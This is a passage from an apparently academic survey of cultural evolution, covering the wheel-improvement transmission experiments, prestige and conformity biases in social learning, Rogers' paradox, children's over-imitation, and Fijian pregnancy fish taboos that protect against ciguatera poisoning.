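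The two sides also disagree about the wider evidence. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that test population size against at least one rival explanation for the complexity of people's tools, such as environmental risk. Two found that population size mattered and six did not. Henrich and colleagues object that some of these studies used census counts, when the theory concerns the number of people who share information. That is a fair reading of *N*, but it makes the theory difficult to refute until somebody measures how much neighbouring groups learn from one another. Tasmania is therefore a doubtful example of the model at work, although this doubt doesn't affect the model's mathematics.

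### The wheel experiment

A model can simply leave out understanding. To test whether people improve a device without coming to understand it, researchers have to measure both the improvement and the understanding. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi did this with students in Lille, France, in a study published in 2019.

Their device was a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which makes 20,736 possible wheels. The students had to find weight positions that got the wheel down the track as fast as possible. Two things decide its speed:

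- When the weights are close to the axle, the wheel is easier to set spinning. Physicists say that it has a low moment of inertia.
- When the weights are uneven, so that the wheel's centre of mass starts high and towards the downhill side, the wheel gets a better start as the heavy part falls.

Moving a weight outwards to raise the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin. One good design keeps three weights close to the axle and moves only the top one out. The researchers chose the wheel because people have poor intuitions about how wheels behave, so the students could not simply apply what they already knew.

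Seventy students formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries. On each try, they chose the positions on a computer, then watched the real wheel roll and saw its speed. The next student in the chain received only the last two designs and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for how well the next student started, which gave them a reason to pass on good designs.

After the five tries, each student took a test of understanding. For each of ten pairs of wheels, they had to say which wheel would be faster or whether there would be no difference. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five.

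The wheels got faster, from an average of 123.6 metres per hour on the last try of the first students in a chain to 145.7 on the last try of the final students. The fastest possible wheel does about 154, so four handovers closed roughly 70% of the gap. The average score on the test of understanding was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the last. The researchers estimated that the score changed by between −0.34 and +0.25 points per generation, so the experiment found no sign of growing understanding but couldn't rule out a gain of up to a point over the whole chain.

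The students' hunches guided their designs. In most of them, the centre of mass lay either at the axle or in the upper part on the downhill side, where it helps. Derex and his colleagues think these hunches certainly speeded up the improvement, though they could not tell whether the hunches came from an inborn sense of physics, everyday experience or school. A background in physics or engineering made no difference to the test scores.

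In Henrich's model, people with only one person to copy lose skill whenever the skill is at all hard to copy. Each student in the chains also learned from only one predecessor, but the chains improved because each design was just four numbers on a screen, which students could copy without error. The computer also reported each wheel's exact speed within seconds. The experiment therefore tests whether people can build on small improvements without understanding them. It leaves out the losses that concern Henrich and the difficulty faced by a Tukanoan cook, who gets no measurement of the cyanide in her bread.

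### What an inherited theory did

Derex and his colleagues ran another 14 chains in which each student also wrote a theory for the next student. The theory had to be shorter than 340 characters and begin "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Passing on a theory could help, because the next student would not have to rediscover what the writer had noticed.

The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Understanding again barely changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better than those who had inherited no theory. Most of the theories were partial or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 received one about the centre of mass, and only six received one that covered both. The other 18 received something irrelevant.

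The theories strongly affected what students tried. Students who had read that weights should be close to the axle built compact, balanced wheels, while those who had read that the top and right weights should be far out built lopsided ones. In the test, students with an inertia theory did better than students without a theory on the inertia questions and worse on the centre-of-mass questions. Students with a centre-of-mass theory showed the opposite pattern.

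An inherited theory probably limits understanding by narrowing what people try, rather than by blinding them to other factors. People then learn only from what they have tried. Students who had inherited no theory but had happened to build only balanced wheels understood inertia better than the centre of mass, as did students who had inherited a theory about inertia. This analysis was exploratory, and some of its groups were very small.

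In this experiment the narrowing did no harm overall, because knowing more about one of two factors made up for knowing less about the other. Derex and his colleagues suspect that it would do more harm with a real tool that depends on many factors. They did not test this, but it is a reasonable guess, because someone with a correct theory about one of ten factors may stop varying the other nine.

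### The objection from Lyon

The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleague Emanuelle Reynaud, in Lyon, were writing an article that argued almost the opposite when they read about the wheel experiment. In *The elephant in the room*, they argue that researchers have explained cumulative technology mainly through social abilities such as teaching and imitation, and have neglected technical reasoning. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the Lyon group came to repeat the experiment and the flaw they noticed in its test of understanding. "No difference" was never the right answer, so students who expected each of the three answers to be correct equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time and lost points for a reason unrelated to wheels.

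The objection makes the score of 4.5 hard to interpret. A student who knew nothing but never chose "no difference" would get five out of ten on average, which is more than the real students got. A student who picked among all three answers at random would get 3.3. But the option also allowed people to reveal a real mistake. Someone who thinks the centre of mass has no effect on speed will sincerely choose "no difference". Without that option, they would have to guess and would be right half the time. The flaw also doesn't obviously explain why the score stayed flat. If students at every point in the chain wasted a third of their answers on "no difference", a growth in understanding would still raise the score, though by less.

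So the Lyon group built their own wheel. They wrote new questions without the "no difference" option and added a control group who took the test without having used the wheel. They collected data in early 2020 and published the study in 2021 as *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. The wheels again got faster along the chains, but this time understanding also increased.

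The same study found that people who used the wheel came to understand it better even when they received nothing from a predecessor, while people who had no contact with it understood it less. This makes the rise in understanding along the chains harder to interpret. Students may have understood more because they had inherited better wheels to think about, so the rise does not show that their understanding improved the wheels.

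Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, then tested how improvements survive being passed on, a question that divides the California and Paris schools. According to the Paris school, learners reconstruct what they receive, and they tend to arrive at the same good solutions because they reason about the same physical object. The experiment gave learners incomplete or degraded information about what their predecessors had done, so they could not simply copy. The researchers concluded in favour of reconstruction. This is a special case of the convergent transformation described earlier, one in which people's changes tend in the same direction because they partly understand how the object works.

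### What Derex and Boyd defend

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, a reply to Osiurak and Reynaud's article, Derex and Boyd say they never claimed that reasoning plays no part, only that a technology can improve without a matching improvement in what individuals understand. That can be true even if the students had useful hunches, and even if a group in some other experiment learned more as it went along.

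Derex and Boyd dispute that people could get very far by reasoning about objects on their own. Laboratory tasks are simple enough to solve in minutes, and participants can study a finished object for as long as they like, so the experiments exaggerate how much anybody can learn by looking at a tool. Much of what looks like reasoning may also be knowledge that people learnt earlier from others. Osiurak and Reynaud had pointed out that physics students would learn more from a lecture by Einstein than people who knew no physics. Derex and Boyd answer that this may reflect what the students had already learnt more than what they learnt from the lecture.

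Derex and Boyd also argue that nobody has time to invent everything they need to survive. Even someone who could work out how to build an Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskins would still need harpoons, warm clothing and much else to live in the Arctic. Teaching and copying therefore do more than make learning faster, since without them many skills would never be worth the effort. They end by proposing that researchers study how reasoning and social learning strengthen each other. Their reply does not address the Lyon replication, in which measured understanding did rise.

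### A third wheel, in Gothenburg

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the wheel experiment again in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, and they doubt that it can settle the argument. Ninety people at the University of Gothenburg took part, in three groups of six chains, and all of them passed on written theories as well as designs. In the control group, people passed on their last two designs, as in Lille. In another group, the experimenter twice asked people to explain their reasoning while they worked, in case talking about the wheel helped them understand it. In the third group, people passed on their two best designs.

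The wheels got faster in all three groups, and neither talking nor handing over the best designs made a noticeable difference. The researchers measured understanding with the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, without the "no difference" option, and by grading each written theory from 0 to 4 for how much it got right about inertia and the centre of mass.

Scores on the pairs rose only slightly along the chains and were unrelated to how fast a person's wheels were. But the written theories improved clearly over the first four generations, by about 0.4 points per generation, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. The theories got worse in the fifth generation, whose members knew that nobody would read what they wrote. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the pairs test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them.

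Their criticism of the test seems right, and it weakens the flat score from Lille. The written theories are also an imperfect measure. From the second generation onwards, people read a predecessor's theory before writing their own, so a good sentence could be passed down and refined, just as the weight positions were. Some of the improvement may reflect the inherited text more than any one person's understanding of wheels. And since theories and wheels both improved from one generation to the next, the link between them does not show which, if either, led to the other.

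Högberg and colleagues also argue that the experiments can measure what people do with a wheel but reveal little about how the makers of the first bows thought. Participants worked through a laptop and never handled the wheel, and at first many did not notice that there was a real one in front of them. They were also educated Europeans who had learned some physics at school, whereas a person who makes a bow has handled wood since childhood and depends on hunting for food.

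### Hadza bows

Interviewing people who make a real tool avoids some of these problems. The Hadza bow-makers described earlier had grown up with bows, made their own and depended on them for meat. Robert Boyd worked on both the Hadza study and the Lille experiment, and each tested understanding by asking people for predictions.

The Hadza men's patchy answers resemble those of the students in the Lyon laboratory, who grasped inertia or the centre of mass but seldom both. The students learned about their wheel by using it, but older Hadza men knew no more than younger ones, which suggests that such learning may level off early. A young man might quickly learn what ordinary use of a bow can teach him, then learn little more because he never makes an unusual bow that would show him something new. The Hadza study did not test that explanation.

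The interviews also rule out the possibility that a few experts among living Hadza understand the bow's design and the rest copy them. But such experts could have existed among the people who developed it.

### How far improvement can outrun understanding

In all three wheel experiments, the device improved when each person started from the last person's designs and saw how well every attempt worked. The results differ on how much the participants came to understand, and much of that difference comes from how the researchers asked. Everyone in these studies understood something. The students in Lille knew roughly where to put the weights before being taught, and the Hadza were right about some features of their bows. The studies do not support popular accounts in which people blindly copy a perfect design.

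The evidence also doesn't support the claim that improvement always depends on better understanding. In Lille, the wheels improved most of the way to the best possible speed while people's ability to predict that speed hardly changed. In Gothenburg, people's scores on similar prediction questions were unrelated to how well they built. Even if the Lyon test is the fairest of the three, it shows only that understanding grew as the wheels improved, not that the improvement depended on it, since a student can inherit a fast wheel without learning anything from it.

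Not knowing why a technique works would matter if the task changed, as it does for a bean-keeper who runs out of ash. On a steeper track, a student who had only inherited good positions would have to experiment again, but she could do so easily because the screen would still show the speed after every run.

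## Choosing whom to copy: prestige and conformity

In the wheel experiments, students saw an exact speed after every run. A young cook or bow-maker usually has much less to go on, because the results of a practice may come slowly, depend on many other things or never become visible. But she can see who follows the practice and how those people fare. Researchers have studied three ways of using that information, which Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, compare:

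- **Success bias** is a tendency to copy people who visibly do well. The cue is the result itself, such as a full jar of beans.
- **Prestige bias** is a tendency to copy people to whom others show respect and attention. The cue is how everybody else treats them.
- **Conformist transmission** is the disproportionate copying of the majority to which Henrich attributes the last steps of cassava processing. The cue is the number of people who follow each practice.

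### Copying the successful

The couples in the bean valley used success bias, which was easy because they could see whose jars were full. Hunting skill is harder to judge. Large animals are scattered and luck plays a big part, so a few weeks' catch is a poor guide. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, adds that people who lack a skill, and so need to learn it, often struggle to recognise it in others.

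A learner who has found the best hunter still does not know which of his habits to copy. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) gives the example of a man who may hunt well because of his tracking, his bows or his sleep, and who may also wear a magic charm. Copying everything makes sense if the charm is little trouble and any of the other habits might matter. But useless habits then spread along with useful ones, and so can harmful ones if the habits together still leave people better off.

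Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, show how much the spread of a better solution can depend on learners recognising it. They simulated very simple neural networks that learned partly from data and partly from one another. The networks could settle on either of two solutions, one easier to find and the other harder but, by assumption, possibly more useful. In one run, 99 networks started with the easy solution and one with the harder. When the networks learned from one another indiscriminately, the harder solution disappeared. When they learned faster from teachers that were closer to the harder solution, all of them eventually adopted it. But Cox and Adams built this preference for better teachers into the model, which leaves the same gap that Clarke and Heyes found in Henrich's account.

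### Copying the respected

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that people give skilled individuals respect in exchange for the chance to watch and learn from them. Learners stay close to them, flatter them and do them favours. A newcomer who cannot judge skill can see who receives this treatment and start by copying that person, as some Fijian women learn food taboos from respected "wise women". Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige from dominance, in which people defer out of fear. Such deference does not help a learner judge whether someone is worth copying.

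The theory works only if respect follows skill, and Jiménez and Mesoudi find the evidence for this mixed. Among the Hadza, men with better reputations as hunters did better in tests of archery, bow-pulling strength and knowledge of animal calls, though their eyesight was no sharper. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, one study found that people respected good hunters, but that schooling and fluent Spanish, not hunting ability, gave a man more influence when the community settled disputes. In another Tsimane study, researchers asked villagers to list the important men and say why. Most of those named held formal positions, and the men named for personal qualities did not know significantly more about medicinal plants. As the world changes, people may go on admiring skills that no longer matter much.

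People also use signs such as age, confidence, job titles and clothes. These are quick to read, but some are easy to fake, and their meaning depends on the group. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that a suit earns little respect among punks, while a multicoloured Mohawk may. Other people's attention is harder to fake, but a person who attracts a few early followers looks more worth following and so attracts more, whether or not the first ones chose well.

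Computer experiments can test whether people use these cues sensibly, because the researchers know everybody's true skill. In 2012 Curtis Atkisson and his colleagues asked people to design virtual arrowheads for a hunting game. Players could copy each other's designs, and they saw how long the rest of the group had supposedly spent looking at each one. They tended to copy the designs with longer viewing times. When the game also showed the other players' scores, people gave the two cues similar weight, even though the viewing times were invented and unrelated to success. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that the players had got used to relying on viewing times, because the scores appeared only in the last of three rounds.

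In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) let prestige arise from participants' own copying instead of inventing cues for it. In groups of about ten, 269 people began a 100-question quiz on geography, art, languages and the weights of objects. On any question, they could answer for themselves or copy a group member who had answered. During the first 40 questions, some groups could see each other's scores when they copied, while others saw only random identity numbers. Over the last 60, people could choose to see how often the group had copied each person in the first part. They preferred this information only when the earlier copiers had seen scores and scores were no longer available. So they used prestige when it contained information about skill that they could not get directly.

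The quiz made this unusually easy to work out, because the instructions and on-screen labels explained what each number meant. In a village, a girl sees whom the older women consult, but she may not know whether they chose that person for her results, her family or her generosity.

Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, varied how much direct evidence of skill people had. They recruited 800 people in groups of ten. On each trial a person saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and had to say which colour was more common. The split was always 42 to 38, and people got it right about 65% of the time. After ten trials alone, each person had 40 more in which they answered and then had to choose a group member whose answer would become their final one. They could see how often the group had copied each member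 so far and, depending on the group, how accurate each member had been over the last one, three, five or ten trials.

When people could see only the last trial, they gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy. The ratio fell to 0.70 with three trials and to about 0.4 with five or ten. So people relied more on prestige when they had little direct evidence, but prestige was also least informative then, because the early followers had little to base their choices on. With ten trials visible, the most-copied people were clearly more accurate. With one trial, the link between accuracy and being copied was so weak that the researchers could not be sure it existed, and several poor performers gathered many followers.

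The researchers also estimated that someone the group had copied twice as often as another person had about 2^2.76, or nearly seven, times as much influence through prestige. A few people therefore ended up deciding for many others. This is efficient if they are the best judges, but it also spreads a respected person's mistakes widely.

### Influence outside the field

People may take medical advice from a famous athlete. Henrich and Gil-White expected prestigious people to have influence beyond their expertise. They reasoned that a learner who cannot tell which habits make somebody successful does best to copy that person generally. But they also wrote that prestige can be specific to a field, so someone who admires computer skills need not defer to a hockey player.

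Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested this with the same kind of quiz and 397 people. When choosing whom to copy, people strongly preferred to see how often others had copied each player on the current topic rather than on the whole quiz. If that was unavailable, they preferred a count from the whole quiz to one from a different topic, and a count from a different topic to random numbers. This ranking was sensible, because people's scores in the two rounds of the earlier quiz had correlated at 0.55 to 0.78 within a topic but only 0.24 to 0.60 between topics. In an experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, three- and four-year-olds likewise followed the preferences of an adult whom bystanders had watched, but only for the kind of object (food or artefacts) in which that adult had attracted attention.

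These results suggest that people copy someone with prestige in another field mainly when they have no better model. Jiménez and Mesoudi call the evidence for celebrities' wider influence anecdotal, but a quiz with clearly separated topics and no celebrities may miss that influence. Celebrities also reach people far more often than local experts do, which could make them influential even if each person discounts their advice. Expertise in the right field doesn't guarantee good advice either. In one study Jiménez and Mesoudi cite, anti-vaccination messages had a particularly strong effect on people's decisions when they came from doctors, although this finding was exploratory.

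Reputation can also outlast performance within one field. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020) analysed programming contests in which entrants could see and reuse each other's code. People who had once held the lead influenced others' entries more than non-leaders did, even in later contests where they never led.

### Following the majority

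Suppose 60% of a village ferments its dough. A newcomer who copies one villager at random has a 60% chance of fermenting hers. She will probably join the majority, but this is not conformity in the sense used here, because random copying leaves the share of fermenters unchanged. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* explains that conformity requires a probability above 60%, and that the difference has large effects over time.

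A standard way of writing this down is

*p*′ = *p* + *D* · *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the share of people who follow a practice in one generation, *p*′ is the share in the next, and *D*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of conformity. The last bracket is positive when more than half the population follows the practice and negative when less than half does, so the majority grows and the minority shrinks. With *D* = 0.5, a share of 60% becomes 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 62.4%, and a share of 40% becomes 37.6%. The change looks small, but it adds up. If nothing else happens, the 60% passes 90% after eight generations.

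Suppose each learner looks at three people at random and does what at least two of them do. If 60% of people ferment their dough, the chance that at least two of the three do is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%, which matches the formula with *D* = 1. If half the learners do this and the other half copy one person at random, 62.4% of learners will ferment their dough on average, which matches the formula with *D* = 0.5.

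Conformity preserves common practices, good or bad, and makes rare ones rarer. In the bean valley, only 10% of households used ash at the start. If the young couples had followed this rule with *D* = 0.5 instead of looking for full jars, the share would have fallen to 6.4% in one generation and kept falling. So conformity cannot explain how a useful practice first became common. Something else, such as success bias or people's own experiments, has to spread it to more than half the population.

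### Why majorities are worth following

Following a majority can still be wise, for a reason the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. If 11 people independently choose between two ways of preparing a root, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the safer one, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 people, that rises to about 98%. A newcomer who knows nothing about roots can therefore do better by following the majority than by asking any one person.

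The calculation assumes that people are right more often than not and that they decide independently. If each of the 11 has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. This could happen if a slow poison makes the dangerous method look better. Even if each has a 60% chance, copying reduces the benefit of numbers. If ten of them copy the eleventh, all 11 agree but are right only 60% of the time. If they split into groups of four, four and three, and each group copies a different independent person, the majority is right about 65% of the time. A newcomer who sees all 11 agree cannot tell which of these cases applies.

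As more people follow the majority, fewer contribute independent judgements, and the majority becomes less informative. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* proposes that some variety survives because people gain from listening to original opinions. Conformity can also fail people whose needs differ from the majority's. In the simulations in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, it helped members of a larger group but gave members of a smaller group with different needs no advantage over copying at random.

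### How far people conform

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, the best-known evidence that people follow majorities, measure social pressure more than learning. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People who judged alone almost never made a mistake, according to *The illusion of conformity* (2026), while those who faced the actors went along with them on about a third of these trials. But many of them knew that the answer was wrong and did not want to stand out, and far fewer went along when they could answer privately in writing. The paper's title also refers to a different mistake, in which researchers take "independent learning" for social influence. If every household in a valley tried ash and found that it worked, they would all use ash without anybody having conformed.

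Later experiments separated social learning from social pressure. Charles Efferson and his colleagues (2008) had people choose repeatedly between two technologies, one of which paid more on average. Some participants saw their own payoffs, while others saw only how many of the first group had chosen each technology. Many in the second group followed the majority more than in proportion to its size, as the theory requires, but others, whom the researchers called mavericks, largely ignored it. Thomas Morgan and his colleagues (2012) had people answer a problem, such as whether two pictures showed the same object from different angles, and then showed them other people's answers before they made a final choice. People used these answers more when they were unsure, when the task was hard, when more people had answered, and when more of those people agreed. Michael Muthukrishna and his colleagues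 (2016) found that people conformed more strongly as the number of options grew, which makes sense because a large majority is less likely to arise by chance among six options than between two.

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) summarise two decades of work on conformity in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*. Only some people conform, and even they do so less than would earn them the most money. More recent experiments find that people conform mainly when they move into a new group whose members already know the local conditions. They conform less when conditions change for everybody at once and the majority is therefore likely to be out of date.

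These tasks are short, have quick payoffs, and mostly involve strangers. They show that people can follow majorities selectively, but we cannot infer from them whether a Tukanoan woman lets her dough stand because everybody else does.

### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that when conditions change, a population with many copiers need not do better than one with none, even if copying saves people the effort of finding things out for themselves. The following example simplifies his model.

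Suppose that in one generation out of five, on average, the right way to plant a crop changes and the old way stops working. A farmer who works out the right way for herself harvests ten sacks of grain but loses the equivalent of four to failed trials, which leaves her six. A copier runs no trials and instead uses the method of a randomly chosen farmer from the previous generation. He harvests ten sacks if that method still works and none if it doesn't.

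When all the other farmers experiment for themselves, a single copier does very well. He copies a method that was right a generation ago and is still right four times out of five, so he averages eight sacks. As others notice and start copying too, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose methods may be several changes out of date. If *x* is the share of copiers and *q* is the chance that a copier has the right method, *q* settles at the value where *q* = 0.8(*xq* + 1 − *x*). When five-eighths of the farmers copy, *q* is 0.6 and a copier averages six sacks, the same as a farmer who experiments. If more farmers copied, copiers would do worse than those who experiment, so the share of copiers settles at five-eighths. The average harvest is then six sacks, the same as before anybody copied.

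In Rogers' paradox, copying spreads because it benefits the first copiers, yet the population ends up no better off. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes the same pattern, in which imitation helps while imitators are few but fails badly when they mostly imitate one another.

A small change in behaviour removes the paradox. Suppose every farmer first copies the old method and tries it on a small plot, which uses one sack, and works out a new method only if the crop fails there. Four times out of five the old method still works and she nets nine sacks. Otherwise she spends four more on experiments and nets five. The average is 8.2 sacks, compared with six before. Magnus Enquist and his colleagues call this "critical social learning". *When does selection favor learning from the old?* reports that the paradox survives in populations with several age groups,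 and that culture raises average success only if it makes individual learning more accurate or reduces the resources it takes. Here copying reduces those resources, because most farmers no longer need to experiment.

Rogers' copiers also chose whom to copy at random, which is why his result encouraged research on more selective copying. The couples who looked for full jars avoided the problem because a full jar was evidence that the method worked. But critical social learning needs a test that reveals failure in time. A copier may wrongly believe she has checked what she copied if the harm takes years to appear, as with cyanide in badly processed cassava, or if she cannot judge the answers she takes from an expert or a machine.

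### Children who copy unnecessary steps

Young children often copy steps even when they can see that the steps are useless, a tendency researchers call over-imitation. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed a puzzle box to young chimpanzees and to children aged three and four. An adult used a stick to get a reward out of the box, and some of the adult's actions, such as poking the stick into the top, did nothing to free it. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both the useful and the useless actions. When it was transparent and they could see that the poking did nothing, they mostly left it out. The children copied the useless actions in both cases.

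Derek Lyons and his colleagues (2007) tried to stop children from copying unnecessary actions. They trained the children to spot such actions on familiar objects, praised them for doing so, and then showed them a new puzzle. The children still copied the unnecessary steps, even when they were in a hurry or had been warned not to. Lyons thinks that children who watch an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object automatically take each action to be part of how it works. If so, they hold a mistaken causal belief rather than copying on trust without one.

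Children may also copy the steps because they see them as the proper way to do things. Ben Kenward (2012) found that preschool children who had seen an adult perform unnecessary steps objected when a puppet left them out. On this interpretation, children are learning a rule, so it doesn't matter whether a step helps to get the reward. This matters for traditions because a person who sees a step as the proper way may keep it even after discovering that it has no effect, while a person who thought it had one may drop it.

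Researchers have also tested whether children over-imitate some adults more than others. In a 2013 experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, five-year-olds copied more useless actions from their head teacher than from a stranger or a researcher they had met the week before. But the head teacher was also familiar and had authority over them, so prestige may not explain the difference. A study published in 2016 tested children aged two to seven with women they did not know. In one version, bystanders watched one woman closely and ignored the other. In another, one woman said she had won five stickers and the other said she had won none. The children copied useless actions equally often from both women, and older children copied more of them than younger ones. This supports Henrich's argument, which requires people to copy steps whose purpose they cannot see, but it is weaker evidence that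 they choose carefully whom to copy.

### The case that people copy selectively

Mercier and Morin argue instead from such research that people judge what others tell and show them, and give it weight only when they have some reason to. *Majority rules* (2019), their review of experiments on how people respond to a majority's opinion, found that people considered how competent and well-meaning its members were. People also usually gave their own opinion too much weight, which is hard to reconcile with blind conformity. In *How Traditions Live and Die* (2016), Morin argues that traditions last mainly because many people find them appealing and pass them on often, and much less because people copy them faithfully.

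Several findings fit this view. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study in which people liked a quotation no better when it came with a famous name than with an invented one, although nothing was at stake and nobody needed expertise to judge it. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a study of 250 children aged four and five, who preferred the majority's answer more strongly when learning words than when learning what causes what. This makes sense because the right word for a thing is whatever most speakers call it, but a majority can be wrong about a cause. Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal (2026), in *It's not who you know*, cite an experiment in which children who saw a majority demonstrate a useless step took its efficiency into account rather than simply copying it.

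Rawlings and colleagues also tested whether popular children copy more. They asked 256 children aged 7 to 11 in English primary schools to name their close friends, then gave them a puzzle box and let them choose between watching an adult first and trying it themselves. Neither the number of friends a child named nor the number of classmates who named the child predicted whether the child chose to watch, or how closely those who watched imitated the adult. The adult was the only person they could copy, so the study doesn't show whether children learn more from their friends.

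Mercier and Morin seem right that people seldom copy indiscriminately. But a learner can choose carefully whom to copy and still adopt every step of a procedure without knowing which steps matter. The quiz players chose well, but someone who copies an answer in a language quiz still doesn't know the language. In the dot experiment, people continued to choose selectively, but badly, when prestige had almost stopped reflecting skill.

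In the same review, Mercier and Morin found that people only sometimes notice when the members of a majority got their opinions from one another. A young woman who sees 40 households letting their dough stand has good reason to do the same if 40 cooks tried both ways and compared the results. If they all learned it from the same grandmother, their agreement reflects only one cook's opinion. She would have to ask them how they learned it to tell the two cases apart.

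## Fijian fish taboos during pregnancy and breastfeeding

On Yasawa Island, in north-west Fiji, nearly all women follow a rule against eating certain sea creatures during pregnancy. The forbidden creatures are the ones most likely to be poisonous. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) studied what the rule protects women from and asked them whom they had learned it from. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had connected a useful custom to the way people pass it on.

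### A poison without taste or smell

Ciguatera is the most common kind of fish poisoning in the tropics. Its toxins come from single-celled organisms that live on coral reef algae. Small fish eat the algae, bigger fish eat the small ones, and the toxins build up, so large predators such as barracuda, grouper and moray eel often carry the most. According to *Current Trends and New Challenges in Marine Phycotoxins*, the toxins have no taste or smell, survive cooking and freezing, and do not change how the fish looks. Even in the worst species, most fish carry too little to make anyone ill. A cook therefore cannot tell which fish are dangerous and can only avoid the species that sometimes are.

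Vomiting and diarrhoea usually start within half a day. *Human Poisoning from Marine Toxins* also describes numbness, tingling and a sensation that cold surfaces seem to burn the skin. *Algal-dromes* estimates about 50,000 cases a year worldwide and reports that deaths are rare.

The danger to a foetus or nursing infant is less certain. Henrich and Henrich cite reports that the toxins can harm a foetus and reach a baby through breast milk, and *Risk Assessment of Shellfish Toxins* agrees that they appear to cross the placenta. But *An Updated Review of Ciguatera Fish Poisoning* finds only isolated reports of this and calls doctors' experience with ciguatera in pregnancy sparse. One woman it describes fell ill at 32 weeks pregnant. Doctors saw no effect on the foetus at the time, but the report did not say what happened later. The harm is plausible, but nobody knows how often it occurs.

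### Three villages and 17 foods

Henrich and Henrich worked in three villages of 100 to 250 people, who lived mainly on yams, cassava and reef fish. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58% had had fish poisoning at least once, and these people averaged about two episodes each. The worst symptoms lasted about a week.

Fijian women interviewed the mothers in private. They asked each mother to list the foods she avoided when pregnant or breastfeeding, then went through a checklist of 17 foods. The checklist included three highly toxic kinds of fish (moray eel, barracuda and rock cod), two moderately toxic animals (shark and sea turtle), and ordinary foods such as fruit, yams and shellfish. Seventy women answered about pregnancy and 61 about breastfeeding.

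At least 87% of women said that each of the five toxic animals was taboo during pregnancy. No other food on the checklist was avoided nearly as often, and fewer than 5% avoided staples such as yams and cassava. Most women also listed red snapper, a well-known carrier of ciguatera that the researchers had left off the checklist. During breastfeeding, the share of women who observed the taboo fell to 52% for shark and 30% for turtle, but most still avoided the three most toxic fish. Henrich and Henrich suggest that women relax these two taboos because nursing mothers need more food and shark and turtle are the least dangerous of the five, though they admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

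The taboo forbids animals that villagers eat at other times, including moray eel and turtle, which they prize. Henrich and Henrich report in *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* that the forbidden kinds made up 17% of the spear-fishermen's catch by weight. A pregnant woman can still eat most kinds of fish.

### How much less poisoning

To find out whether the taboos work, the researchers took reproductive histories from 75 women, who had had 269 pregnancies between them, and asked when they had suffered fish poisoning. They then compared the rates at different times in the same women's lives:

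| Time of life | Poisonings per 100 women per year | Reduction from ordinary adult life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 | – |
| Pregnant | 4.3 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 | 61% |

The article's main claim is that the taboos reduce poisoning by 30% in pregnancy and 60% in breastfeeding. The 30% figure matches the last 28 weeks of pregnancy (1 − 4.8/7.0 = 0.31), while the whole of pregnancy would give 39%. The lower figure is fairer because many women avoid fish altogether in the first three months, when the smell disgusts them, and this would reduce poisoning even without a taboo.

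These rates are based on few poisonings. The 269 pregnancies total about 200 years, so a rate of 4.3% a year means roughly nine poisonings, compared with 14 at the ordinary rate. The breastfeeding figures mean about ten poisonings, compared with 25 at the ordinary rate. In the researchers' statistical tests, the differences were still larger than chance would easily produce.

### Whether the taboo causes the difference

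Henrich and Henrich say their figures do not prove that the taboos reduce poisoning, because something else about pregnancy or breastfeeding might. The best test would compare women who keep the taboos with women who don't, but almost everybody keeps them. Henrich and Henrich also point out that breastfeeding women say they crave fish and need more food, yet have the lowest rate of poisoning. This makes it less likely that their rate is low simply because they eat less fish.

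Women were poisoned less often when breastfeeding than when pregnant, even though they keep fewer taboos while breastfeeding. Dropping the taboos on shark and turtle probably made little difference, because none of the 43 people who could name the fish behind their latest poisoning blamed either. But that doesn't explain why the rate was lower. The researchers suggest that women's resistance to the toxins recovers after birth, in which case the taboos would not account for all of the 60% reduction.

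The women also had to remember illnesses from years or decades earlier. A woman past childbearing probably remembers recent years better, and in those years she was neither pregnant nor breastfeeding. Those years may also have been more dangerous, because ciguatera may be getting more common as coral reefs die. Both effects would make the taboos look more effective than they are. A woman might also hesitate to admit that she got ill from a forbidden fish while pregnant. The study did nothing to rule out these possibilities, though they seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

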